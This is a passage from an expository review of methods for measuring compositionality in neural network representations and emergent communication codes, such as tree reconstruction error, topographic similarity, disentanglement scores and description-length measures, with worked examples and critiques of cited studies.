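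An error of 0.25 means little by itself. If the network multiplied all its numbers by ten, the error would rise to 25, although the code would be no less regular. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Andreas often uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

The error is also measured on the same inputs used to determine the parts. If we add a green triangle to the set, and nothing else is green or a triangle, we can rebuild it perfectly wherever the network puts it. A stricter test is to leave out each object in turn and predict its position from the others. In the altered code, the predicted position of the blue square is (1, 3) + (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), which is 2 away from its true position. The other three predictions also miss by 2, so the average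 squared error is 4 instead of 0.25.

The error also depends on the composition function. An unrestricted function can always bring the error to zero, because it can be a lookup table. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) tested more restricted functions on several invented codes for coloured shapes, including some with random messages. Addition gave much the same scores as a linear function, which multiplies each part by a fitted matrix before adding. But a small neural network was flexible enough to give even the random codes a low error.

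This is a reason to be cautious about *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019), which uses a small neural network to combine the attributes of each object in a picture. The paper reports lower errors for models trained on several kinds of data than for models trained on one. That comparison may well be sound, since the same test was used for every model, but the errors themselves are hard to interpret.

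### What Andreas found

Andreas first followed the error during training. In each trial, a network saw two pictures of handwritten digits that shared a feature or a pair of features, such as an 8 on a black background. It had to decide whether a third picture showed the same thing. Andreas took the vector that the network computed from the first two pictures as its representation of the shared concept, and used addition to combine the features. Over ten training runs, the networks reached an average accuracy of 75.2%. (They could not have reached 100%, because two examples do not fully determine the concept.)

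Andreas compared the reconstruction error with mutual information, which measures how much information the representations carry about the pictures. Both started low, rose, and then fell together. Their correlation was 0.70 over the ten runs and 0.71 in the part of each run after mutual information had peaked. He considers this consistent with the idea that networks discover compositional representations as they discard irrelevant detail. But the error was low at the start only because the representations hardly distinguished one input from another. Some of the later fall may have a similar cause, since representations that carry less information are easier to rebuild.

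In the second experiment, Andreas scored individual phrases. He trained word embeddings on 250 million words of news text, treating each two-noun compound as a single word so that it had its own vector. He then compared each compound's reconstruction error with human ratings of how far its meaning follows from its parts. The correlation was −0.34, so compounds that people considered more compositional tended to have lower errors. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest.

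In the third experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. The speaker saw two objects, each with two attributes, and sent a four-character message. The listener had to work out the attributes of both objects from the message. During training, each pair of networks saw only two thirds of the possible combinations.

Adding the parts would not work here, because "green square, blue triangle" and "green triangle, blue square" have the same four parts and so the same sum. Andreas used a linear function that can move characters to different positions in the message but can't replace them with other characters. He measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the real and rebuilt messages.

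Pairs with a lower error had a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between their reward on familiar combinations and on new ones (correlation 0.50). But they also tended to earn less reward overall (correlation 0.57 between error and reward), partly because of the trivial strategy mentioned earlier, in which the speaker always sends the same message. A pair using this strategy has a low error and does equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which would account for some of the first correlation. The strategy can't be the whole explanation, because both correlations remained among pairs that earned more than half the possible reward on new combinations (0.6 for the gap and 0.38 for reward).

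Individual pairs could also generalise well without a low error. In one example from Andreas, a language with an error of 4.30 had a reward of 0.61 on new combinations, slightly higher than the 0.59 for a more compositional language with an error of 2.96. Andreas also proved that a low error limits how far apart the representations of similar inputs can be, which relates TRE to topographic similarity, a score based on such distances.

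### Comparison with random parts

One check against constant messages and similar cases is to divide the error with the real parts by the error with parts assigned at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the real parts help. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) used this ratio in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning* because some training methods produce representations that are easier to rebuild from any parts at all.

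We can similarly shuffle the labels of the four objects for the altered code. A third of the possible shuffles give an error of 0.25, a third give 2.25 and a third give 2.5. The average is 1.67, so the ratio is 0.25 / 1.67 = 0.15. For a constant code, both errors are 0 and the ratio is undefined. If we added a little random noise to a constant code for a large set of objects, the ratio would be close to 1, as it should be.

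Sylvain and colleagues used the ratio on networks that had to recognise kinds of birds, animals and scenes absent from their training pictures. The networks had only a list of attributes for each new kind, such as the colour of a bird's wings. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy was −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes, so networks with more compositional representations tended to do better. Sylvain and colleagues suggest the relationship is weak for scenes because the attributes are averages for each kind of scene, and a particular picture may not show them.

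These correlations are across very different training methods. With the smaller of two network designs, a network trained to classify birds had a ratio of 0.76 and an accuracy of 27%. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures, had a ratio of 1.06 and an accuracy of 12%. Reconstruction requires keeping background details, which could worsen both the ratio and the accuracy. The correlation of −0.90 is therefore weak evidence that making a given network more compositional would make it more accurate.

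### Scoring single examples

Finding out which sentences in a data set are compositional requires a score for each one. TRE can provide this, as it did for the noun compounds, but the experimenter has to find a suitable composition function for whole sentences. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, let a neural network learn the function.

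Dankers and Titov use networks that work up the tree of an expression, combining two vectors into one at each step. Such a network could still carry every word to the top of the tree and process them all in the last step, so the structure doesn't guarantee composition. They therefore train a second network with a bottleneck that limits how much information can pass upwards. They tried three kinds of bottleneck: a penalty on information, randomly disabling units during training, and using fewer units. The Bottleneck Compositionality Metric is the distance between the representations that the two networks produce for the same input. Because separately trained networks may encode the same thing in different ways, they either train the second network to match the first or align the two sets of vectors afterwards. A small distance suggests that little is lost when the network has to compose the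 input step by step.

They tested the idea on sums that included planted exceptions, where a zero in the right half of the expression takes the value of the leftmost number. For example, (3 + 2) + (0 + 4) would normally be 9, but here the zero counts as 3 and the answer is 12. A network can solve an ordinary sum by passing up only the result of each bracket, here 5 and 4. To get 12, it must also pass up the 3 and the presence of a zero in the other bracket. About 12% of the 14,903 training expressions were exceptions. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the exceptions far more than on ordinary sums, and the metric tended to rank them as less compositional.

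Dankers and Titov then ranked sentences from film reviews by how compositionally their sentiment arises. Sentences in which two positive parts make a positive whole tended to rank as more compositional than sarcastic sentences or those in which the whole reverses the sentiment of its parts. There is no agreed ranking to check this one against, but it did predict difficulty for a recurrent network, which classified 50.5% of the most compositional sentences correctly and only 39.4% of the least compositional. The gap was smaller for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer from 2019, which got 54.6% and 51.6%. RoBERTa got 56.5% when the data was divided randomly, which is higher than either figure, so the difference between training and test sentences may have mattered as much as compositionality.

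The metric depends on the tree as well as the sentence. Dankers and Titov point out that an expression may look non-compositional only because the tree divides it badly.

### What does a high cosine similarity mean?

Studies of language models usually take the vector of each part from the model itself instead of fitting it. They combine the vectors and report the cosine similarity between the result and the model's vector for the whole. Even a similarity of 0.9 may not indicate a good reconstruction, because unrelated vectors can be just as similar.

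In the regular code, the red square is (1, 3) and the blue circle is (4, 1). They share neither colour nor shape, and their cosine similarity is 0.54. Suppose the network appends a third number, always 20, to every representation. The vectors become (1, 3, 20) and (4, 1, 20), and their similarity rises to 0.98. The extra number carries no information, but it makes all four vectors point in nearly the same direction.

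Something like this happens in real language models, whose vectors tend to cluster in a narrow cone. Liu and Neubig (2022) met the problem in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, where they applied a version of TRE to 823,000 English phrases and four models, including BERT and GPT-2. They tried to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two halves. A weighted sum plus a constant vector usually worked best. For "green eggs and ham" in BERT, the prediction was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant. For most models, the predicted vectors were very similar to the true ones. To correct for the cone, Liu and Neubig divided the distance between the prediction and the true phrase by the distance between the prediction and a random phrase.

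Even so, the phrases with predictable vectors were generally not the ones people find compositional. Liu and Neubig collected human ratings of about 1,000 phrases, which correlated with the models' scores at only −0.05 to 0.19. Raters judged "noble gas" to be closer in meaning to "gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble".

Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of similar frequency because common phrases tend to get higher compositionality ratings in earlier datasets, including the one Andreas used. Some of Andreas's correlation of −0.34 may therefore reflect how common the compounds are.

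#### Compound words

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six ways of predicting the embedding of a compound word from the embeddings of its two words, using 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". Multiplying the two vectors number by number failed completely. Ridge regression, a linear method with fitted weights, did best, but simple addition came close.

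As a baseline, Nagar and colleagues took the similarities between random pairs of compounds. They then measured how far the predictions' similarities differed from the baseline with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. These are the results for simple addition:

| Embedding model | Average cosine similarity | Divergence from baseline |
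|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 |
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 |

By cosine similarity alone, BERT is the most compositional model and OpenAI's is the least. The baseline changes this ranking, because BERT also gives random pairs high similarities. But the divergence may not be able to rank the other three models. One common way of calculating it has a maximum of about 0.833. If Nagar and colleagues used that version, all three models are near that maximum, and their scores show only that the predictions are easy to tell from random pairs.

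That is a modest achievement, since two random compounds usually share no words. A harder test would compare the prediction for "bookstore" with other compounds that contain "book" or "store". The models' scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings of how well the parts predict the meaning (0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT).

Nagar and colleagues also tested made-up compounds, such as "zoodough". With simple addition, Mistral's average similarity was 0.862 for these and 0.854 for real compounds. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not their training data. The result suggests that the models had not simply memorised each compound. However, both tests used the same trained models, so the result can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

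#### Sentences

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used a stricter test. They left out each combination of parts in turn and predicted it from the rest. Their data included 2,458 sentences labeled with the concepts they mention. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The sentences covered 47 concepts in 90 combinations, and Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same combination. They fitted a vector for each concept, added the vectors for the missing combination, and compared the sum with its true average. Then they repeated the test with shuffled labels.

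The first three columns of this table give their results. SBERT is a version of BERT for sentence embeddings, and the Llama model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns show two ways of using the baseline. One is the difference between the two similarities. The other is the cosine distance for the real labels divided by the distance for the shuffled ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Difference | Ratio of distances |
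|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.281 | 0.44 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.120 | 0.35 |
| BERT before training | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.0002 | 0.98 |
| BERT after 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.107 | 0.53 |
| BERT after 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.044 | 0.51 |

The network with the highest similarity in the table, 0.9884, has learned nothing. Its vectors are so alike that the wrong labels give as high a similarity as the right ones, and both the difference and the ratio show this.

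The two corrections don't always agree. Llama has a much smaller difference than SBERT but a better ratio. Guo and colleagues report that compositionality drops in SBERT's last layer, where the similarity falls from 0.941 to 0.776. But the similarity for shuffled labels falls further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the difference is largest in the last layer. The ratio is still worse there than in the layer before it (0.44 against 0.34). A baseline is necessary, but researchers still have to choose how to apply it.

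Guo and colleagues also found that the true embedding was among the five embeddings closest to the predicted one for 59% of combinations with SBERT, 57% with OpenAI's model and 52% with Llama, compared with 4% to 5% for shuffled labels. This test doesn't depend on how narrow the cone is. But the untrained BERT scored 44%, the same as BERT after a million steps of training. Even random weights turn similar strings of words into similar vectors, and sentences about the same concepts probably share many words. A model can therefore do well on this test because of how the sentences are worded, without having learned any composition.

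The prediction worked less well for single words. Guo and colleagues tried to build words from a root and its suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "-y" and "-ly", in word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. The average similarity was 0.44, higher than in every shuffled version, but they acknowledge that much of the information in the vectors remained unexplained.

#### Parts that have already met

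A part's embedding is reusable only if it stays much the same when the part appears with different parts. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the vectors for two pieces of a word add up to something like the vector for the whole word. The language model processes the pieces separately in one version of the test and together in the other. The sums matched the whole-word vectors better when the pieces were processed together, and this held for every model, including members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

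When a model processes "book" and "store" together, the vector for each can contain information about the other. In the extreme case, both vectors could be copies of the vector for "bookstore". Their sum would then point in exactly the same direction as that vector, but neither would be useful for building the vectors for "bookshelf" or "storeroom".

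## Do communication codes that score as more compositional generalise better?

Andreas's experiment with speakers and listeners belongs to a field called emergent communication, in which researchers train networks to invent a code. In a common version, the speaker (or sender) describes an object in a short string of symbols, and the listener (or receiver) must reconstruct the object from the string. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training adjusts both networks until the receiver usually gets the object right.

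This setting is easier to study than word and sentence embeddings because the researcher chooses the objects' attributes and the messages are short enough to inspect symbol by symbol.

### Three scores for a code

Topographic similarity (topsim) is high if similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, it takes the distance between the objects, such as the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between their messages. The distance between messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

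topsim = Spearman correlation of d(object i, object j) with d(message i, message j), over all pairs

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two scores for more specific kinds of code. Positional disentanglement (posdis) is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. It uses the entropy H, the number of bits needed to specify something, and the mutual information I, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Let s be the symbol in a given position, a₁ the attribute that it reveals most about, and a₂ the runner-up. Then:

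posdis = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) ignores order. It replaces the symbol in a position with n, the number of times that a given symbol occurs in the message:

bosdis = average over symbols of [I(n; a₁) − I(n; a₂)] / H(n)

All three scores have a maximum of 1. The table applies them to three codes for four equally common objects.

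| | Fixed-order code | XOR code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 00 | 00 | AC |
| red square | 01 | 01 | AD |
| blue circle | 10 | 11 | BC |
| blue square | 11 | 10 | DB |
| **Topographic similarity** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Positional disentanglement** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **Bag-of-symbols disentanglement** | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The fixed-order code sends (c, s), where c is the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and s is the shape (0 for circle, 1 for square). The first digit carries 1 bit of information about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is 1 bit, so it contributes (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 to positional disentanglement. The second digit does the same for shape, so the average over the two digits is 1.

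The XOR code sends (c, c XOR s), where c XOR s is 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. These are the two numbers from the earlier example of parts that people would not think of. The first digit again contributes 1. The second digit alone gives no information about either the colour or the shape, so it contributes 0 and the average is 0.5. A receiver can still recover both attributes exactly, since the XOR of the two digits gives the shape.

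Bag-of-symbols disentanglement gives the free-order code a perfect score because A means red, B blue, C circle and D square, wherever they occur. The fixed-order code gets 0 because it uses the same digits for colour and shape, so "01" and "10" contain the same symbols but describe different objects. All three codes identify every object, but they rank differently on each score.

### The 2020 experiments

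Chaabouni and colleagues gave their objects two to four attributes with up to 100 possible values each, and varied the message length and the number of symbols. They trained a sender and a receiver, both small recurrent networks, on 90% of the possible objects and tested them on the rest, which were new combinations of familiar values. They usually ran each setting ten times and kept the runs with over 99.9% training accuracy.

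Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of possible objects (correlation 0.86), from zero with two attributes of ten values each to often nearly perfect with 100 values each. The variety of combinations in training also mattered. When Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from larger sets, so that each value appeared with a smaller share of the others, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then to 22.8%.

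The scores explained much less. Within each of 141 settings, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated each score with accuracy on new combinations. The correlation was significant for at least one score in only 4 settings. At their 1% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 4 such settings if the three scores were independent.

But with ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass that threshold, so this count can't rule out a moderate relationship. The range of scores among successful codes is better evidence. In a setting with 10,000 objects and three-symbol messages, codes with over 98% accuracy had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

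Chaabouni and colleagues examined two codes from this setting, both with over 99% accuracy on new combinations. The code with a positional disentanglement of 0.70 mostly used its third symbol for one attribute and its second for the other. When the first two symbols were shuffled between messages, the receiver could still identify the third symbol's attribute 89% of the time. The first symbol was useless by itself but resolved ambiguous cases. In the code with a score of 0.05, the receiver needed all three symbols, and it identified at most 8% of objects correctly when any one of them was shuffled.

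High positional disentanglement did seem to predict good generalisation. Among all codes scoring above 0.5 on it, 90% had an accuracy above 80% on new combinations, compared with 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional disentanglement is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. "Sufficient" is a little strong for 90%, and that figure pools all the settings, so differences in the number of objects may partly explain it.

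The scores predicted much better how well a new receiver could learn the code. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders from pairs that generalised well and trained new receivers to understand them. In the setting with three-symbol messages, all three scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the new receiver's accuracy on new combinations, and of 0.85 to 0.87 with its speed of learning. The correlations were weaker but still positive for a smaller receiver and for one with a different architecture. The original receiver had developed alongside its sender and could adapt to an irregular code as it formed, which may be why the scores were less predictive of how well it generalised.

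### Codes written by hand

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, replaced the sender with fixed codes whose compositionality they could control. Each object had two attributes with 31 possible values. The separate code sent the two values as they were, and the mixed code sent their difference and their sum, both modulo 31. For the values 5 and 3, the separate code sends (5, 3) and the mixed code sends (2, 8). A single symbol of the mixed code gives no information about either attribute, so the code's positional disentanglement is 0, but the two symbols together determine both values.

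They trained receivers on three tasks and tested them on a random fifth of the objects. For one type of recurrent network, the table shows accuracy on new combinations and the number of passes through the data needed to learn the training set.

| What the receiver must output | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| the two values | 97% (5.3 passes) | 8% (20.1 passes) |
| their difference and sum | 6% (20.1 passes) | 97% (5.5 passes) |
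| other mixtures of the two values | 0% (30.0 passes) | 0% (26.6 passes) |

Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that there is nothing special about a compositional code independent of the task. They suggest that researchers might do better to aim directly for generalisation and fast learning, and that the emphasis on compositionality may be a human-centred bias.

The table supports their point about tasks. But the mixed code is perfectly compositional if the parts are the difference and the sum, and it did well when the receiver had to output those. In Chaabouni and colleagues' task, recovering the original attributes, the compositional code did better, by 97% to 8%. These receivers were also newcomers learning a fixed code, and Chaabouni and colleagues found that the scores mattered for such learners.

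Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that one can always invent a task to suit a given code, but argue that in ordinary life the same factors matter again and again. Many languages have a word for water, and a word for "water and the wind is blowing" would be much less useful.

### Synonyms and free word order

Another reply is that the codes were compositional but the scores didn't reflect it. In the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), which reprints a 2023 paper with Kenny Smith, Conklin points out that human languages are full of irregularities that lower these scores. English has several words for loving someone, "bank" has several meanings, and "went" expresses both going and the past. Basque allows more than one word order for "Ollie saw Ernest".

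Synonyms can lower a code's positional disentanglement without making it harder for the receiver to read. Suppose the sender of the fixed-order code chooses at random between two symbols for red, and between two others for blue. The first position now has an entropy of 2 bits but still carries only 1 bit of information about colour, so its contribution to positional disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.5.

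Conklin therefore measures variation separately, with scores for synonyms, symbols with several meanings, free word order, and positions used for different roles. To score synonyms, Conklin finds the position in the message where each word is expressed most consistently, then divides the entropy of the symbols there by the highest possible entropy. With 26 letters (at most 4.7 bits), a word that is equally likely to appear as A or E (1 bit) scores 1 / 4.7 = 0.21.

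In Conklin's experiment, networks exchanged messages of up to six letters about 15,625 meanings, each with a subject, a verb and an object. The experiment used three sizes of network, with 20 runs of each. One test set was a random sample, and a harder one used the compound divergence method of Keysers and colleagues. Average accuracy was about 97.5% on the random sample and between 73% and 82% on the harder test. Yet average positional disentanglement was only 0.08 to 0.24. Topographic similarity was 0.14 to 0.21, although even a perfectly regular code scored only 0.62 on this task.

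Conklin also tracked the smallest networks during training. Early on, more regular codes did better on the harder test, but this relationship faded as the codes became regular enough for the task. This could help explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who scored only fully trained pairs, found so little sign of this relationship.

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) gives some support to this picture. It extracts recurring pieces of messages and their meanings, and finds that each piece tends to have a single basic meaning, but several pieces often share the same meaning. This makes sense because training penalises ambiguous messages but not redundant vocabulary.

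Conklin takes successful generalisation as evidence that a code is compositional. On that definition, compositional codes generalise by assumption, so experiments can't test whether they generalise better. A code that works for new objects must have some regularity, because a completely arbitrary code could not work for them. But the symbols of a regular code need not correspond to the attributes, and those in Kharitonov and Baroni's mixed code don't.

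### More complex ways of combining parts

Korbak and colleagues argue that most scores recognise only the simplest kind of composition, in which "blue circle" means whatever is both blue and a circle. "Good cook" doesn't work this way, because it doesn't simply mean someone who is good and a cook. One of their invented codes uses "x" for boxes and "!x", or "not a box", for circles. The "!" has a regular function, but it doesn't stand for any set of objects.

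They applied seven measures to nine codes, six of which combine their parts in these more complex ways. Andreas's tree reconstruction error, with a linear composition function, was the only measure on which all six scored as compositional. The others, including the three scores above, detected only the easiest cases.

But new receivers generalised poorly with five of the six codes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receivers may have lacked the capacity to learn those codes. If so, a measure that covers more kinds of composition may predict less accurately how well a particular network will generalise, because some kinds are harder to learn than others.

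### Were the tests too easy?

Auersperger and Pecina mainly object to the tests, because when a random 10% of objects is held out, every value has appeared in training with most of the others. They used objects with two attributes of 100 values each, but let the value 0 appear in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their harder test used all the other pairs containing a 0. They compared the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues with a design that had done well on SCAN, and ran each 20 times.

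| | Original networks | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy on harder test | 0% | 42% |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Every pair that did well on the harder test had high positional disentanglement or topographic similarity, but many pairs that scored high on these measures failed the test. Auersperger and Pecina therefore conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues found it sufficient but not necessary.

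This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the successes came from the modified networks, whose design could have produced both the higher scores and the better generalisation. When Auersperger and Pecina trained receivers on perfectly regular handwritten messages, the original receivers scored only 44% on the harder test, while the modified ones scored 100%. So the original receivers might have failed that test no matter what code their senders developed.

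The harder test may also measure something other than recombination. In the failed runs, the receivers usually got the other value right and replaced the 0 with the same wrong value, whatever the other value was. They were combining the parts correctly but had not learned one of them. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge the objection that one or two examples may be too few to learn a symbol.

### Practice in 2026

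Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, reviewed about ten years of research. Of the 35 studies they compared, 26 tested generalisation, 26 calculated topographic similarity and 12 used other measures. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) also uses topographic similarity, and *From Signals to Structure* (2026) uses it as the main indicator for codes that language models develop over 200 rounds of a game.

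Other papers use different measures. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) reports five, including positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement but not topographic similarity. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that matches each bit of the meaning with the bit of the message that carries the most information about it. This score would also give the XOR code 0.5.

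In one recent experiment, higher-scoring codes generalised better. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained networks to watch videos of balls and send messages that let a receiver judge which ball was bouncier and which had more friction. Over 80 runs, positional disentanglement had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on new combinations of the two properties. Codes that scored above 0.4 averaged 79.3% accuracy, and the rest averaged 75.9%. Networks that had to describe each ball with a single symbol, and so could not use separate parts, still reached 71.2%.

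Kaszyński's scores aren't comparable with the older ones, because he divides by the highest mutual information instead of the entropy. If a position has an entropy of 1 bit and reveals 0.1 bits about one property and nothing about the other, it contributes 0.1 under the original formula and about 1 under his.

Bailey and colleagues found that neither topographic similarity nor generalisation reliably indicates the other, so they recommend reporting both. This narrows the disagreement, but researchers still differ over whether a low-scoring code that generalises is non-compositional or is compositional in a way that the score misses. Some now report several scores for this reason. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which compares codes developed by people and by language models, adds measures of synonyms and word order to topographic similarity.

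Bailey and colleagues also want to extend topographic similarity with other distance measures, such as Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores their order. Using Jaccard similarity would raise the score of the free-order code in the table from 0.5 to 1 but lower the score of the fixed-order code from 1 to 0.

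## Can the parts be inferred from the representation itself?

Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity both require the researcher to specify the parts in advance, so a network that uses different parts can get a low score, as the XOR code did. Elmoznino and colleagues try to avoid this by looking for whatever parts give the shortest description of a network's vectors (*Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, conference version, 2025).

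### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to specify them than to list them. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, since any general-purpose language can simulate any other.

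Let Z be the vectors that a network produces for a sample of inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z has four components:

- A language, p_w, gives the probability of each sequence of symbols.
- The sentences, W, describe each vector with one such sequence. A sentence with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so common sentences are cheap.
- A function, f, turns each sentence into a predicted vector.
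- Corrections make up the difference between the predicted vector and the real one. Larger errors need more bits.

The sentences need not resemble any human language. For a vision model, they might list the objects in a picture and how they are related. The total cost is

K(Z) = K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

and the program must choose the language, the sentences and the function together to make this total as small as possible. The compositionality of the representation is then

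C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)]

The score is the information in the vectors divided by the information still needed to specify them once the sentences are known. It is high if the vectors contain a lot of information and a simple function can build them accurately from the sentences. If the function is a huge lookup table, the score is close to its minimum of 1. A constant representation also scores about 1, because its sentences carry almost no information.

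In an easier variant, the researcher supplies the sentences, such as the messages in a communication game or lists of known attributes, leaving only the function to be found. The score is K(Z) / K(Z|W^L), where W^L is the supplied sentences. But this variant again depends on the researcher's choice of parts.

### Ten words and a thousand sentences

Suppose the language has 10 words and every sentence has three of them. This gives 1,000 possible sentences, which we take to be equally common. We collect 10,000 vectors, each with a section of 32 bits for each word in its sentence, and assume that the function makes no errors. Each sentence costs log₂ 1,000 = 9.966 bits, so all the sentences together cost about 99,658 bits. (We ignore the few bits needed to describe the language.)

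If the vectors are arbitrary, the function must be a table of 1,000 vectors with 96 bits each, which takes 96,000 bits. The score is (99,658 + 96,000) / 96,000, or about 2. If each word always contributes the same 32 bits, ten word vectors are enough and take 320 bits. The score is (99,658 + 320) / 320, or about 312.

So the measure separates the two cases very clearly. But the scores also depend on how many vectors we collect and on the size of the errors:

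| Vectors collected | Correction per vector | Score with lookup table | Score with word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 2.04 | 312 |
| 100,000 | none | 11.4 | 3,115 |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 1.51 | 1.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 bits | 1.99 | 2.00 |

Without errors, both scores grow with the sample size, because we count the function once but a sentence for every vector. With 3 million vectors, even the lookup table would score 312.

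When there are errors, the corrections grow with the sample, and eventually the function's description length hardly matters. Both scores then approach 1 + 9.966 / 10, or about 2, and the measure no longer distinguishes an arbitrary code from a regular one. This requires a sample in which every sentence occurs many times. With 16-word sentences there would be 10¹⁶ combinations, and no realistic sample could cover the whole lookup table. Still, two scores are comparable only if the samples are the same size, and it would help to report the function's description length separately.

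A representation can also score high without depending on the input. Suppose a network ignored its input and filled each vector with ten random zeros and ones. The best sentence for each vector would be the ten digits themselves, and the function would only have to copy them. The score would be very high, although the network would be useless for any task.

### Tests on constructed vectors

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested the measure on vectors they generated with known programs, so they could calculate every term. By default, they used 1,000 sentences of 16 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10. Each word had a short list of numbers. They joined the lists for each sentence into a vector of 64 numbers and added a little random noise. They then changed one property at a time and compared C(Z) with topographic similarity.

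A further experiment used sentences that followed a grammar and had a vocabulary of 100 words. A program parsed each sentence and repeatedly combined two neighbouring vectors into one, using a different matrix for each grammatical rule, until a single vector remained.

| Change | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| longer sentences | rises | falls |
| larger vocabulary | rises sharply, then falls | falls |
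| more numbers per word | falls | rises |
| numbers assigned to groups of words instead of single words | falls | falls |
| more grammatical rules | falls | follows only loosely |

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C(Z) matches intuition in every row. When sentences get longer but the vectors stay the same size, more of the variety comes from combining words. A one-word vocabulary can't express anything, and with a very large vocabulary, most of the variety comes from the individual words. Assigning numbers to groups of words makes a word's contribution depend on its neighbours, as in an idiom. A language is less compositional if it needs more rules to express the same range of things.

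The intuition about the number of dimensions is the most debatable. A network that uses the same ten words and joins them in the same way doesn't obviously become less compositional when each word gets a longer vector. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute the fall in C(Z) to the growing table of word vectors. But with the default settings, this table contains only 40 numbers, while the noise consists of 64,000, and both grow in proportion to the length of the vectors. The information needed to correct the noise therefore probably explains most of the fall, and this information has little to do with how the parts combine.

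The scores are also exact only if the program that generated the vectors is the shortest one, which isn't always the case. When the numbers belong to groups of four words, the table has 10,000 entries, but 1,000 sentences of 16 words contain only 4,000 such groups. A shorter program could leave out at least 6,000 entries, which would raise the score, although it would probably still be lower than the score for single words.

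### Tests on emergent and natural languages

For real languages, Elmoznino and colleagues used the easier variant and estimated K(Z|W^L) by prequential coding. In this method, a hypothetical sender transmits the vectors one by one to a receiver who already has the sentences. Both start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first vector in full, and both train their networks on it. The networks then predict the second vector from its sentence, and the sender transmits only the correction. Both retrain on the two vectors and repeat this for each remaining vector. The estimate is the total number of bits sent.

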